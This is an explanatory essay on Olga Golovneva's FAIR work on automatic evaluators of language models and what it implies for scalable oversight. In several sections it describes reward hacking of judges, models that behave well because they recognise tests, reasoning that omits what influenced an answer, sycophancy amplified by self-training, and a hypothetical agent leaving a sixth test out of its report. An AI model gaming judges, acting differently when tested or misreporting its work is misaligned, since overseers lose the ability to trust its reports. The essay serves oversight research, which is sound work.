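# What Olga Golovneva's research on AI evaluators implies for scalable oversight

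## What is scalable oversight, and where does Golovneva's work fit in?

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Olga Golovneva has worked at FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, on the related problem of building automatic evaluators that score what language models write. Developers use such evaluators to compare and train models, so an evaluator's mistakes can affect how those models behave.

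Researchers use "scalable oversight" in two senses, both of which appear in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016) meant the problem of making good use of limited human oversight while training AI, where the constraint is people's time. Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) meant the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, where the constraint is people's ability. A source of judgments that takes little of people's time eases the first problem. It helps with the second only if the judgments are right, which is much harder to find out.

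### A report that its reader cannot grade

Suppose an AI agent has run five safety tests on a newly trained model, and the model has passed them all. The agent gives a researcher a report to grade. In it, the agent argues that each test misses a dangerous model half the time, so a dangerous model would pass all five only about 3% of the time (one half to the fifth power), and the new model is therefore probably safe.

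The arithmetic holds only if the tests fail independently. If all five share one weakness, a dangerous model that passes the first test will pass the rest, and the figure is 50%. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. A model with that ability could behave well in all five tests for the same reason. The researcher can see that the test report is clear and its sums are correct, but she finds nothing in it that settles which figure is right. She did not design the tests and could not have run them in the time available.

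The numbers here are invented, but Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe the difficulty in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute. They call this kind of work a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning that it lacks clear criteria for success and human judgement of it is systematically flawed. A second and third reviewer may therefore make the same mistake as the first. They think training on the reviewers' grades makes this worse, because it concentrates the errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. In physics, later experiments would usually expose such a mistake, but here a dangerous model could be put into use because of a wrong grade before anyone found out.

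### Training from human preferences

The grades matter so much because of how developers train chatbots. The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with people comparing answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking gives a set of preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. Four ranked answers give six pairs, and nine give 36.

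The developers then train a reward model, which is a model whose scores serve as the training signal for another model, to reproduce the labellers' choices. For a single pair, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the loss (the quantity that training makes as small as possible) in essentially this form:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the answer the labeller chose, $y_r$ the answer the labeller rejected and $r$ the reward model's score. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that the chosen answer is better. Equal scores give 0.5, and a two-point lead for the chosen answer gives about 0.88. The loss shrinks as that lead grows. In the last stage, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Several of the FAIR papers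 use a later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves.

A labeller's knowledge of a task reaches the model only through one mark per pair, and the loss doesn't account for whether that mark is correct. If the researcher with the five-test report prefers confident reports to hesitant ones, the reward model learns to give confident reports higher scores.

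The FAIR papers raise several objections to relying on these human labels. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) points out that human preference judgments are costly and go stale as models improve. A newer model writes different answers and makes different mistakes, and the old comparisons contain neither. Labels for single steps of reasoning cost even more. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) considers it generally infeasible to have people annotate every step once datasets grow larger, more diverse and more challenging. These objections concern time and money, so they belong with the 2016 sense of scalable oversight.

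Another objection concerns people's ability to evaluate hard tasks. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that superhuman systems will need "superhuman feedback", and that a reward model trained on human preferences may be stuck at the human level. The alignment researcher Jan Leike makes much the same point in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He says that AI progress lets models do harder tasks but doesn't let people reliably evaluate harder ones, and he expects RLHF to start failing when models can do tasks that are too hard for people to evaluate reliably.

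Verifiable tasks, whose final answers a program can check, avoid much of this. Examples are mathematics problems with known results and code that has to pass a set of tests. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, credit such checks with much of the recent progress in mathematical reasoning and programming, because developers can score large numbers of attempts without a person reading each one. A program can't check creative writing, answers to open-ended questions, or the report on the five tests in this way.

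### Helping the supervisor

Most scalable oversight proposals keep a person as the final judge and try to make the judging easier. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim, and the person assesses the arguments instead of the underlying task. Recursive reward modelling arranges reward models in a hierarchy that is supposed to rest on human judgement. A step-level judge (often called a "process reward model") rates each step of a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its final answer or verdict. A critic model writes feedback on an answer, naming its errors and suggesting repairs.

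The case for using critics rests on the hope that finding one flaw is easier than grading a whole answer. In the experiments of *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model answered a question, a weaker model criticised the answer, and the strong model then revised it. The revisions improved the strong model's performance, and so did training on the critiques. However, the method requires critiques that don't mislead, and someone still has to know when they meet that condition.

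The field has more proposals than results so far. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for debate is mostly theoretical, and the evidence for step-level judges comes mainly from mathematics and code, where a program can often verify single steps. The same review considers it too early to rank the methods for AI agents in production. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) surveys studies of weak models judging stronger ones, which have found that this works in some settings and fails in others. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* could cite no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate or recursive reward modelling would work in a case like the five-test report, since neither has a good way of combining pieces of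 evidence that may be wrong for the same reason.

### Replacing the supervisor's labels

In the FAIR papers of 2024, the labelling is instead done by an LLM-as-a-judge, a language model that developers prompt or train to score or compare a model's outputs. Such judges are already widely used. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, both of FAIR, count them among the standard building blocks of frontier models.

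In self-training, a model can judge its own answers. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which Golovneva co-wrote, a round of self-training starts with a seed model that plays three roles. As actor, it writes several answers to each prompt. As judge, it reasons in writing about each answer and scores it out of five. As meta-judge, it compares two of its own judgments of the same answer and picks the better one. The best and worst answers, and the best and worst judgments, become preference pairs for training the next version.

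Such judges often show position bias, favouring a response because of its place in the prompt, and length bias, favouring the longer response. Both can contribute to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score from a judge or reward model without doing what the score was meant to measure. The Meta-Rewarding team cites this risk as one reason to train the judge along with the actor, since an actor that keeps improving while the judge does not may overfit the judge's scores.

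The team aims to address the "super alignment" challenge, by which it means steering AI systems whose abilities surpass the human level and whose actions people can no longer judge. It calls self-judging a particularly promising approach and concludes that self-improvement "without any human feedback" is a promising direction for achieving super alignment. The team describes scalable oversight as a separate direction, in which models assist human supervision, and considers its own method closest to using AI feedback to train AI.

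The two approaches fail in different ways. If the researcher with the five-test report has a critic, the critic might write that every test depends on the model not noticing that it is being tested. She can check that remark far more easily than the whole report, and then set the grade herself. If the critic misleads her, her grade will be wrong, but she can still revise it. If an LLM judge grades the report instead, its score goes straight into training. This approach is attractive because the score isn't limited by what she knows, so it may be better than hers would have been. But the judge may also overlook the weakness the tests share, especially if the same model wrote the report, and then there may be no one left in the process to notice it. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems with shared weights and training data to make more strongly correlated mistakes than human researchers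 do.

The boundary is not entirely sharp. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that much of the research on scalable oversight also produces training signals. One line of this research trains strong models on labels from weaker ones. A useful test is whether a person's judgment still decides what counts as good when a new answer comes in. Yang and colleagues use a similar idea to define five levels. At L0, people judge each instance. At L1, a reusable evaluator applies criteria that people supplied. At L2, the rewards no longer depend on human evaluation, and at the two levels above that, models also generate their own tasks and environments. Yang and colleagues warn that the signal becomes easier to exploit as it rests on less independent evidence.

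Meta-Rewarding sits between L1 and L2. Its loop collects no new human labels, but the judge uses a fixed five-point rubric, and the researchers trained the seed model on answers that people had ranked before the first round began. Claims that such a model improves "without human supervision" therefore apply to the loop, not to the starting point, which still contains a good deal of human judgment.

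### Golovneva's part in the work

A computer-science bibliography lists at least 22 papers by Olga Golovneva between 2020 and 2025. The earliest are about conversational assistants and the transfer of skills between human languages, and many of the later ones are about model architecture or training data. Five are about evaluators. She is the first author of ROSCOE (2022), a suite of metrics for scoring step-by-step reasoning, and a co-author of the other four. Shepherd (2023) presents a model trained as a critic, Self-Taught Evaluators and Meta-Rewarding (both 2024) cover judges that improve without new human preference labels, and StepWiser (2025) presents a judge of individual reasoning steps.

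Her senior collaborators include Jason Weston and Sainbayar Sukhbaatar, who both co-wrote StepWiser. Weston also co-wrote Self-Taught Evaluators, but Sukhbaatar did not. Both men co-wrote Self-Rewarding Language Models, the direct forerunner of Meta-Rewarding, but Golovneva did not, so the case for "superhuman feedback" is her colleagues' and hers only by association. StepWiser lists her affiliation in August 2025 as FAIR at Meta, as does *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), where she is the last of 14 authors and one of two contacts for correspondence.

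By then Weston had publicly qualified the programme's aim. In December 2025 he and Foerster called the goal of autonomous self-improving AI "misguided", saying it was neither the fastest nor the safest route to superintelligence. They argued for "co-improvement", in which people and AI systems do research together and people continue to steer it. Their overview of self-improvement methods lists the reliability of self-generated judgments as an open problem. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, called co-improvement a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 437*).

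Golovneva did not co-author that paper, but she and Weston are both authors of later work on self-judging. Tan and colleagues train models to follow an answer with a written verdict on whether it is safe or correct, or on how confident the model should be in it. Some of the training signal comes from a stronger judge model and, on mathematics problems, from a rule-based check of the answer. People do not grade the individual answers.

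Golovneva appears to have made no public statement on scalable oversight or AI risk. The listing for her keynote at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, has no abstract (Golovneva, in *Keynote #3*). Any implications for oversight are therefore inferences from her papers. Most of those papers have many authors, and their purpose is to build better evaluators and models, with oversight at most part of the motivation.

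## Can errors in a model's reasoning be found automatically?

Language models can reach a right answer through wrong steps. *ProcessBench* (2024) is a test set of 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each flawed solution. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on the easiest problems (GSM8K, arithmetic word problems) and 51.8% on the hardest (Omni-MATH, olympiad problems). A program that checks only final answers therefore misses more bad reasoning as the problems get harder.

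Golovneva worked on three attempts to examine the reasoning itself. The latest, from 2025, finds the first error in about 70% of flawed solutions to the easiest problems and 54% of those to the hardest. All three relied at some point on someone who already knew the right answer, and a supervisor of very capable AI may have no such person to ask.

### Measuring resemblance and contradiction

For *ROSCOE* (2022), Golovneva and her co-authors read explanations by GPT-3 and other models of the time and sorted the mistakes into nine types. Three are faults of presentation: bad grammar, repeated steps, and steps the solution doesn't need. Two concern the problem text: a step can misstate a fact from it ("factuality") or add irrelevant or false information to it ("hallucination"). The other four are a missing step, steps that contradict each other ("coherency"), a lack of general knowledge ("commonsense")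 and wrong arithmetic.

The team then defined 18 metrics in four families, each metric scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Semantic alignment metrics compare single reasoning steps with single sentences of the problem. Semantic similarity metrics compare longer stretches of text. Logical inference metrics check for contradictions. Language coherence metrics rate the grammar and how well GPT-2, an older language model, can predict the text.

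The alignment metrics start by turning each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is close to 1 when the sentences mean similar things. Each reasoning step $h_i$ gets a score from the problem sentence $s_j$ that it most resembles:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1 + \max_j \cos(h_i, s_j)}{2}$$

Suppose a solution has three steps, whose highest cosines are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The steps' alignment scores are then 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the score for the whole chain is their mean, 0.77.

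This score measures how closely a step resembles the problem, not whether the step is correct. If the problem mentions 15 four-legged animals and a step mentions 51, nearly every word still matches. The cosine can stay close to 1, so the step scores well even though the error carries into later steps. The correct step "so there are 60 legs" resembles nothing in the problem and may score lower. To address this, the team trained the model that produces the vectors on correct reasoning paired with deliberately corrupted reasoning. On ASDIV, a set of one-step arithmetic problems, the correlation between the best alignment metric and the presence of a planted error was 0.879 with the trained model, compared with 0.198 and 0.515 with two off-the-shelf models. But the training included the kinds of error that the team later tested for, and a supervisor won't usually know in advance which mistakes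 to expect.

The logical inference metrics use a separate classifier, which estimates the probability $p_{\text{contr}}$ that two sentences contradict each other. The self-consistency score of a chain depends on its worst pair of steps:

$$1 - \max_{j<i} p_{\text{contr}}(h_i, h_j)$$

If one pair has a contradiction probability of 0.9, the chain scores 0.1, even if the rest is sound. A second metric compares the steps with the problem text in the same way and might catch the 51 animals. Neither metric can detect a chain that is wrong but consistent with itself and with the problem.

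The team had expert annotators mark the errors in 965 chains from five datasets, then used Somers' D to measure how well the scores agreed with these annotations. Among pairs of chains where one has a given error and the other doesn't, D is the share that the metric ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. A D of zero is no better than chance, and 0.638 means that the metric ranks about 82% of pairs correctly if there are no ties.

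| Dataset | Task | Best alignment or similarity metric | Best logical inference metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Counting and similar reasoning about a passage | 0.824 | 0.584 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 0.638 | 0.345 |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.799 | 0.531 |
| CosmosQA | Commonsense questions | 0.658 | 0.444 |
| SemEval | Commonsense questions | 0.535 | 0.372 |

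These figures make the method look better than it is, since each is the highest across error types and metrics, and the alignment and similarity column also takes the best of three vector models. Even so, the metrics that test for contradictions score lower than those that measure resemblance on every dataset.

The metrics in the table need no reference solution, but seven of the 18 metrics need one, including those for missing steps and missing general knowledge. This is hard to avoid, because noticing that something is missing requires knowing what should be there. The team also found no threshold that works across datasets. A cut-off that separates good chains from bad ones on one dataset would flag almost every chain on another, including the good ones. To set a threshold for a new kind of task, a supervisor would first need examples whose errors she already knew.

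### Putting the criticism into words

Nobody can tell from a score of 0.77 what to fix. In *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a critic that explains its objections in writing. It had 7 billion parameters and learned from about 8,000 examples, most of them from Stack Exchange and Reddit, where people answer questions and others reply to the answers. The team kept replies that contained phrases such as "wrong" or "you're right", and replies after which the answer's writer edited it. A reply that called an answer wrong also needed more votes than the answer. A further 1,317 examples came from paid experts, who saw the correct answer next to the one they were criticising.

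Human raters judged Shepherd's feedback about as good as ChatGPT's, preferring it 49.6% of the time. Shepherd got the top score for helpful suggestions more often, but it also misjudged more answers. The study did not test whether the feedback helped people grade answers more accurately, which is what a supervisor would want.

The team also had GPT-4 rate the feedback from one to seven. The instructions said that feedback should score four or more only if it correctly judged whether the answer was right. GPT-4 gave an average of 4.69 to feedback from Alpaca, a small model that tended to praise every answer, but people gave it 2.91 because most of its verdicts were wrong. GPT-4 also rated another small critic, SelFee, slightly above Shepherd (5.49 against 5.37), while people rated it well below (3.84 against 4.41). According to Wang and colleagues, SelFee often made general suggestions, such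 as adding more examples to an answer that already had plenty, and GPT-4 routinely gave these high scores. They recommend asking GPT-4 to choose between two pieces of feedback instead, since its choices agreed better with people's judgments than its ratings did.

In one case, a user asked for papers in which two authors share the same full name. The answer listed three searches for names such as "Frank Frank". SelFee and ChatGPT called the answer informative, and GPT-4 scored their critiques six and four. Only Shepherd objected, and GPT-4 scored its critique two. The team attributes the low score to a gap in GPT-4's knowledge. Shepherd's wording probably hurt its score too, because the critique reads like a muddled post from the person who asked the question.

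An overseer who knows less than her critic is in the same position as GPT-4. If she believes a wrong answer is right, she will mistake a true objection for an error by the critic and mark it down. If the critic is then trained on her marks, it will learn to leave out the objections she most needs to hear. The critic can reduce this danger by making claims she can check herself, such as that each link leads to a search for one name and not to a paper with two authors.

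A rater that knows the answer can also misjudge feedback. In another case, a football team played 22 games and won eight more than it lost, and the question was how many it won. The model answered 22. The feedback called this correct and then calculated 14. GPT-4 had been given the right answer, 15, but still rated the feedback five out of seven, saying that it "clearly confirms that the answer is wrong".

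### Judging one step at a time

In StepWiser (2025), Xiong and colleagues judged each step by measuring what happens after it, instead of relying on people's opinions. They first trained a model to divide its own solutions into "chunks", each with a single purpose, such as setting up an equation. The usual method, splitting at blank lines, often separates an equation from the sentence that introduces it. Using chunks reduced the average number of steps in their 7-billion-parameter model's solutions from 9.9 to 6.8, and the model solved as many problems as before.

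After each chunk, the model continues the solution 16 times, and a program counts how many continuations reach the known answer. The share that do, $\hat{Q}_i$, estimates the chance of success from that point. The team tried several rules for turning this estimate into a label.

Under the absolute rule, a chunk is good if $\hat{Q}_i$ is above zero, so a single success is enough. Under the ratio rule, it is good only if $\hat{Q}_i / \hat{Q}_{i-1}$ is above a threshold, which was 0.8 for the team's smaller model and 0.7 for the larger. Suppose a chunk cuts the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.30. It passes the absolute rule but fails the ratio rule, because the ratio is 0.5. An intermediate rule, Rel-Effective, adds to $\hat{Q}_i$ a weighted change in the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds. With the larger model's weight of 0.8, that gives about 0.30 − 0.17 = 0.13, which is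 above zero, so the chunk passes. It would fail if it cut the chance of success to 0.20.

With only 16 continuations, some labels will be wrong by chance. If eight continuations succeed from before a harmless chunk and six from after it, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold, so the chunk is labeled bad.

The judge is then trained on the labels with reinforcement learning. It reads the problem, the earlier chunks and the new one, writes an analysis, and gives a verdict. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, whether or not the analysis is sound.

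On ProcessBench, a judge must find the first wrong step in a solution or say that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracies on flawed and on flawless solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores zero. The best version of the 7-billion-parameter judge, trained with the Rel-Effective labels, scored 61.9. A classifier that was trained on the same kind of labels but gave verdicts without reasoning scored 39.7.

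The team also removed parts of the method one at a time, using the ratio rule, under which the full judge scored 60.5. Without written reasoning, the score fell to 47.9. Most of this drop came from missed errors, according to the paper's breakdown, although Xiong and colleagues describe it as a general decline. On the MATH problems, accuracy on flawed solutions dropped from 62.6% to 37.6%, while accuracy on flawless ones barely changed. The score also fell to 47.9 when the team stopped balancing the number of good and bad chunks in the training data. That judge was too lenient, approving 95.5% of the flawless GSM8K solutions but finding the first error in only 42.5% of the flawed ones, compared with 66.5% for the full judge.

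The judge can also guide a model while it works. If the judge rejects a chunk, the model discards it and tries again, up to five times. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 73.3% to 79.0%. The classifier, which doesn't reason, raised it to 76.7%, achieving more than half of that gain.

False alarms do little harm in this kind of search, since rejecting a good chunk only means another attempt. They would burden a human supervisor more. On Omni-MATH, the best judge found the first error in 54.4% of flawed solutions, but it also reported an error in about half of the flawless ones.

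### Where the labels come from

StepWiser doesn't need people to label the steps, but it does need problems with known answers. The team discarded every problem whose answer its checking program couldn't verify, along with problems that the model solved in all or none of 16 attempts. If the model never succeeds, its estimated chance of success is zero before and after every chunk, so the labels can't distinguish good chunks from bad ones. The method therefore works on problems that a program can check and the model can already solve at least some of the time, whereas scalable oversight is mostly concerned with tasks that meet neither condition.

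Known answers are also an imperfect guide to whether each step is correct, because a model may recover from a mistake or reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and either will make a wrong step look harmless. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared three sources of step labels. On ProcessBench, human annotation gave the best results with the least data, an LLM judge came second, and labels from continuations came last despite having the largest dataset. StepWiser's relative labels and reasoning judge improve on the usual method, but they don't remove this weakness. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still describes step annotations as particularly important for ProcessBench.

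Known answers may not be necessary. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) place a marker for "correct" or "incorrect" after each step and measure how probable a language model finds each marker. They do this for many solutions together and train a step-level judge to agree with the most probable pattern of markers. The judge located first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model did when it scored each solution separately. But the judge learns from a language model's own probabilities, so no outside check corrects it when those probabilities favor the wrong marker. The test of error-finding was again in mathematics.

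### Does the written reasoning show how the model got its answer?

All these methods assume that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, but models don't always write down what influenced them. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful if the prompt affects the answer through the written steps, and unfaithful if the prompt can also affect the answer without going through them.

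To test whether a model's reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user prefers answer B. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) found rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open-weight models. The rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgement, but three methods of deciding this, applied to the same cases, differed by up to 12.9 points, far less than the gap between the best and worst models. A step-level judge would be little help here, since reasoning that omits the hint can still be free of errors at every step.

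It is also hard to tell from the text which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used continuations much as StepWiser does, but ran 50 from each point and measured how much each step changed the chance of reaching the model's eventual answer. In one solution, of two similar remarks about a possible mistake, one left that chance unchanged and the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. They then trained critics to find the influential steps from the text alone. For wrong answers, the critics reached roughly half of the best score that measurement noise allowed, but for correct answers they reached only 10% to 20% of it.

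Part of the success on wrong answers may come from an easy clue, because the influential step was often the one that stated the final answer. Influence also doesn't measure whether a step is correct. A step can be essential to an argument and still leave the chance of success unchanged if the model would almost certainly have written it anyway. Although the result doesn't refute StepWiser, which was tested on errors that people had marked, it suggests that a judge reading only the text will struggle to learn labels based on changes in the chance of success. When Du and colleagues measured the chance of a correct answer, as StepWiser does, their critics did even worse.

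Step-level checking can still test whether an argument is sound, because that doesn't depend on how its author came to write it. In the report on the five safety tests, a good judge could flag the unsupported assumption of independence, and the researcher could act on that without knowing why the agent made the assumption. But the judge couldn't warn her about a sixth test that the agent had run and left out of the report.

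## Can a judge improve without human labels?

StepWiser gets its labels from problems with known answers, but most requests to a chatbot have no known answer. In two papers from 2024, Golovneva and her co-authors tried to train judges for such requests without collecting new human labels. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, a language model wrote pairs of responses, one meant to be worse than the other. The resulting judge did as well on a standard test as one trained on human labels, though it agreed with people only slightly more often than before training. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, a model graded its own judgments. The model's answers improved in every round, but most of the improvement in its judging did not last.

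### Building a pair with a known winner

The judge in *Self-Taught Evaluators* reads an instruction and two responses, writes out its reasoning and picks the better response. Suppose the instruction is "A train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 85 minutes. When does it arrive?" A language model first gives its best answer, 11:05. It then writes a similar instruction with a different meaning, such as "A train arrives at 9:40 after 85 minutes. When did it leave?", and gives its best answer to that, 8:15. The second answer is wrong for the original question, however clearly the model explains it. The first is therefore the intended winner, although no person has compared the two.

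Wang and colleagues also tried asking the model directly for a bad answer. On RewardBench, a test in which a judge picks the better of two responses, that method scored 80.7, compared with 83.8 for the similar-instruction method.

The current judge then evaluates each pair 15 times, with some randomness so that its verdicts can differ. The team keeps one randomly chosen judgment that picks the correct response, and discards the pair if all 15 are wrong. The team then trains the next judge on the remaining judgments, starting from the seed model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, rather than from the previous judge.

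Discarding the pairs that the judge gets wrong in all 15 attempts removes the hardest ones. If the judge picks the intended winner one time in ten, it has a 79% chance of doing so at least once in 15 attempts ($1 - 0.9^{15}$), so the pair usually stays in the training data. If it picks the intended winner one time in a hundred, that chance is only 14%. Mistakes that the judge almost never detects will therefore rarely appear in its training data.

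The filter also does harm when the intended winner isn't better. A good judge will reject the "winner" most of the time, but the team keeps one of the few judgments in its favor. In an example from the paper, a user asks for the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000. Both responses give 35% and use nearly the same words. The judge prefers one because "percentage difference" is a more specific term than "percentage calculation". A judge trained on such judgments learns to justify preferences between nearly identical responses.

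*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a later FAIR project, adapted the method to questions about images and kept a pair only if the judge chose correctly with the responses in both orders. This filter kept only 19% of the data at the start and 43% by the fourth round. The judge's accuracy rose from 38% to 54% on one benchmark, but only from 32% to 33% on the safety questions of another. The team had not generated any harmful content for the judge to learn from.

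Lin and colleagues also found that, for questions with short answers, using the model's most common answer to choose the intended winner produced a better judge than using the true answer. This was partly because more pairs survived the filter. They suspect that knowing the true answer also helps less than expected because a judge can pick the right response for a bad reason, such as its style.

### How much the judge improved

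The team compared its synthetic pairs with HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 human annotations, using the same seed model and training method. RewardBench gave these scores:

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed model) | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Synthetic pairs, one round | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Synthetic pairs, five rounds | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
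| Human labels, one round | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| Human labels, three rounds | 87.0 | 95.0 | 74.2 | 91.2 | 87.8 |

After one round of training, the judge trained on human labels scored higher than the one trained on synthetic pairs. After more rounds, the judge trained on synthetic pairs finished 1.3 points ahead of the best judge trained on human labels. A different kind of reward model, trained on the same human labels but giving scores without written reasoning, reached 88.8. The synthetic pairs were therefore a good substitute for this set of human labels, but not clearly better.

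Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions and safety. The reasoning score rose by only 2.5 points, even though the team had chosen instructions that called for reasoning. The way the pairs are built may explain this. The answer 8:15 answers the wrong question, though its steps are sound, and a judge can learn to spot that without getting better at finding errors in an argument.

The judge's agreement with people rose only slightly, from 77.8% to 78.9%, on MT-Bench, a set of questions for which people have compared models' answers. The rise was not steady from round to round. There may not have been much room for improvement, since GPT-4 reached only 79.1%. Agreement rose more on held-out HelpSteer2 comparisons, which people had also labelled, from 65.5% to 71.0%.

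The judge also kept a position bias, even though the team had balanced the training data between the two positions. On RewardBench, the judge scored 91.1 when the better response always came second and 85.5 when it always came first.

### The human input that remains

*Self-Taught Evaluators* used instructions that human users wrote in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. People also labelled the tests that showed the judge was improving. The judge was not entirely self-taught, because another model, Mixtral, wrote the response pairs and the first round of judgments. When Llama supplied both, the first-round score was 81.4 instead of 83.9.

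Humans probably contribute most through the seed model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a capable model that is "already reasonably aligned" with human preferences, or with legal or policy requirements. Without one, they could not expect sensible judgments in the first round.

An experiment by the UK AI Security Institute suggests why the starting point matters. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave open models particular flaws, then trained them further on their own outputs using seven methods that need few or no labels. One was a simplified form of self-rewarding, in which a model scores a single answer of its own and trains on both the answer and the score. Reward hacking usually became less common, but sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong arithmetic, rose by an average of 6.0 percentage points under self-rewarding.

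Across the methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction tuning and hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to human feedback in the earlier training. The FAIR papers started from instruction-tuned models, so their results may depend on that feedback. Those results don't show that self-training would be safe for a model that starts with a flaw its own judge also has.

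### A model that grades its own judgments

*Meta-Rewarding* builds on *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, in which Yuan and colleagues first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of judging answers. A model wrote the judgments, and the team kept those whose scores agreed with human rankings. The trained model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them, and the team used DPO to train it on the highest- and lowest-scored answers.

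After two rounds of this, the model's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. The judging examples had already raised it from 65.1% to 78.7%, so most of the improvement came from human rankings. The model's answers also more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues note may have helped it in comparisons. They leave open whether reward hacking can occur.

Self-Rewarding trains the model to answer but gives it no new training in judging. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Golovneva and her co-authors added that training. Their seed model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, acts as both actor and judge. It writes seven responses to each prompt, then scores each response 11 times, and the average is used as the final score.

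To train the judge, the team picks the response whose 11 scores vary most, since the judge is least certain about it. The model then acts as meta-judge and compares the 11 judgments two at a time, in both orders. There are 55 possible pairs, so this takes up to 110 comparisons.

A win counts for less in the position that wins more often. If the first judgment shown wins 60% of the time, a win from first place counts 0.4 and a win from second place counts 0.6. The team then gives each judgment an Elo score, a rating of the kind used for chess players. It chooses the scores $\varepsilon$ that best fit the weighted results under this model:

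$$P(\text{judgment } m \text{ beats judgment } n) = \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in the reward model's loss. The judgments with the highest and lowest Elo scores form a preference pair for the judge, unless the winning judgment is too long. DPO then trains the model on these pairs and the actor's pairs together.

### Keeping the answers short

The judge favours long responses, so always choosing the highest score would make the answers longer with each round. To prevent this, the team treats all responses near the top score as equally good and chooses the shortest. A parameter $\rho$ between 0 and 1 sets how wide this top tier is:

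$$\big[(1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\, S_{\min},\; S_{\max}\big]$$

Suppose the seven responses have scores from 3.8 to 4.8, and $\rho$ is 0.4. The lower edge of the top tier is 0.6 × 4.8 + 0.4 × 3.8 = 4.4. The team therefore chooses a short response that scores 4.45 over a long one that scores 4.8. The rejected response is the longest one in the bottom tier, which runs from 3.8 to 4.2.

In the fourth round, the actor's answers averaged 2,212 characters with the control off and 2,003 with $\rho$ at 0.4. The rule counters the judge's bias by overriding its ranking, but doesn't remove the bias. The researchers could not have done this for a bias nobody had noticed.

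### Better answers, according to GPT-4

The team tested the actor on two benchmarks that use GPT-4 as the grader. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and Arena-Hard has harder questions. The AlpacaEval figures below are corrected for answer length.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| After initial training on judging examples | 25.5% | 24.2% |
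| Self-Rewarding with length control, four rounds | 35.5% | 27.3% |
| Meta-Rewarding, four rounds | 39.4% | 29.1% |

Both methods began by training on the earlier paper's judging examples, which are based on human rankings. That initial training accounts for 3.6 of the 8.5 points that Meta-Rewarding gained on Arena-Hard. The meta-judge's own contribution, the gap between the last two rows, is about four points on AlpacaEval 2 and less than two on Arena-Hard, where each score has a margin of error of about two points.

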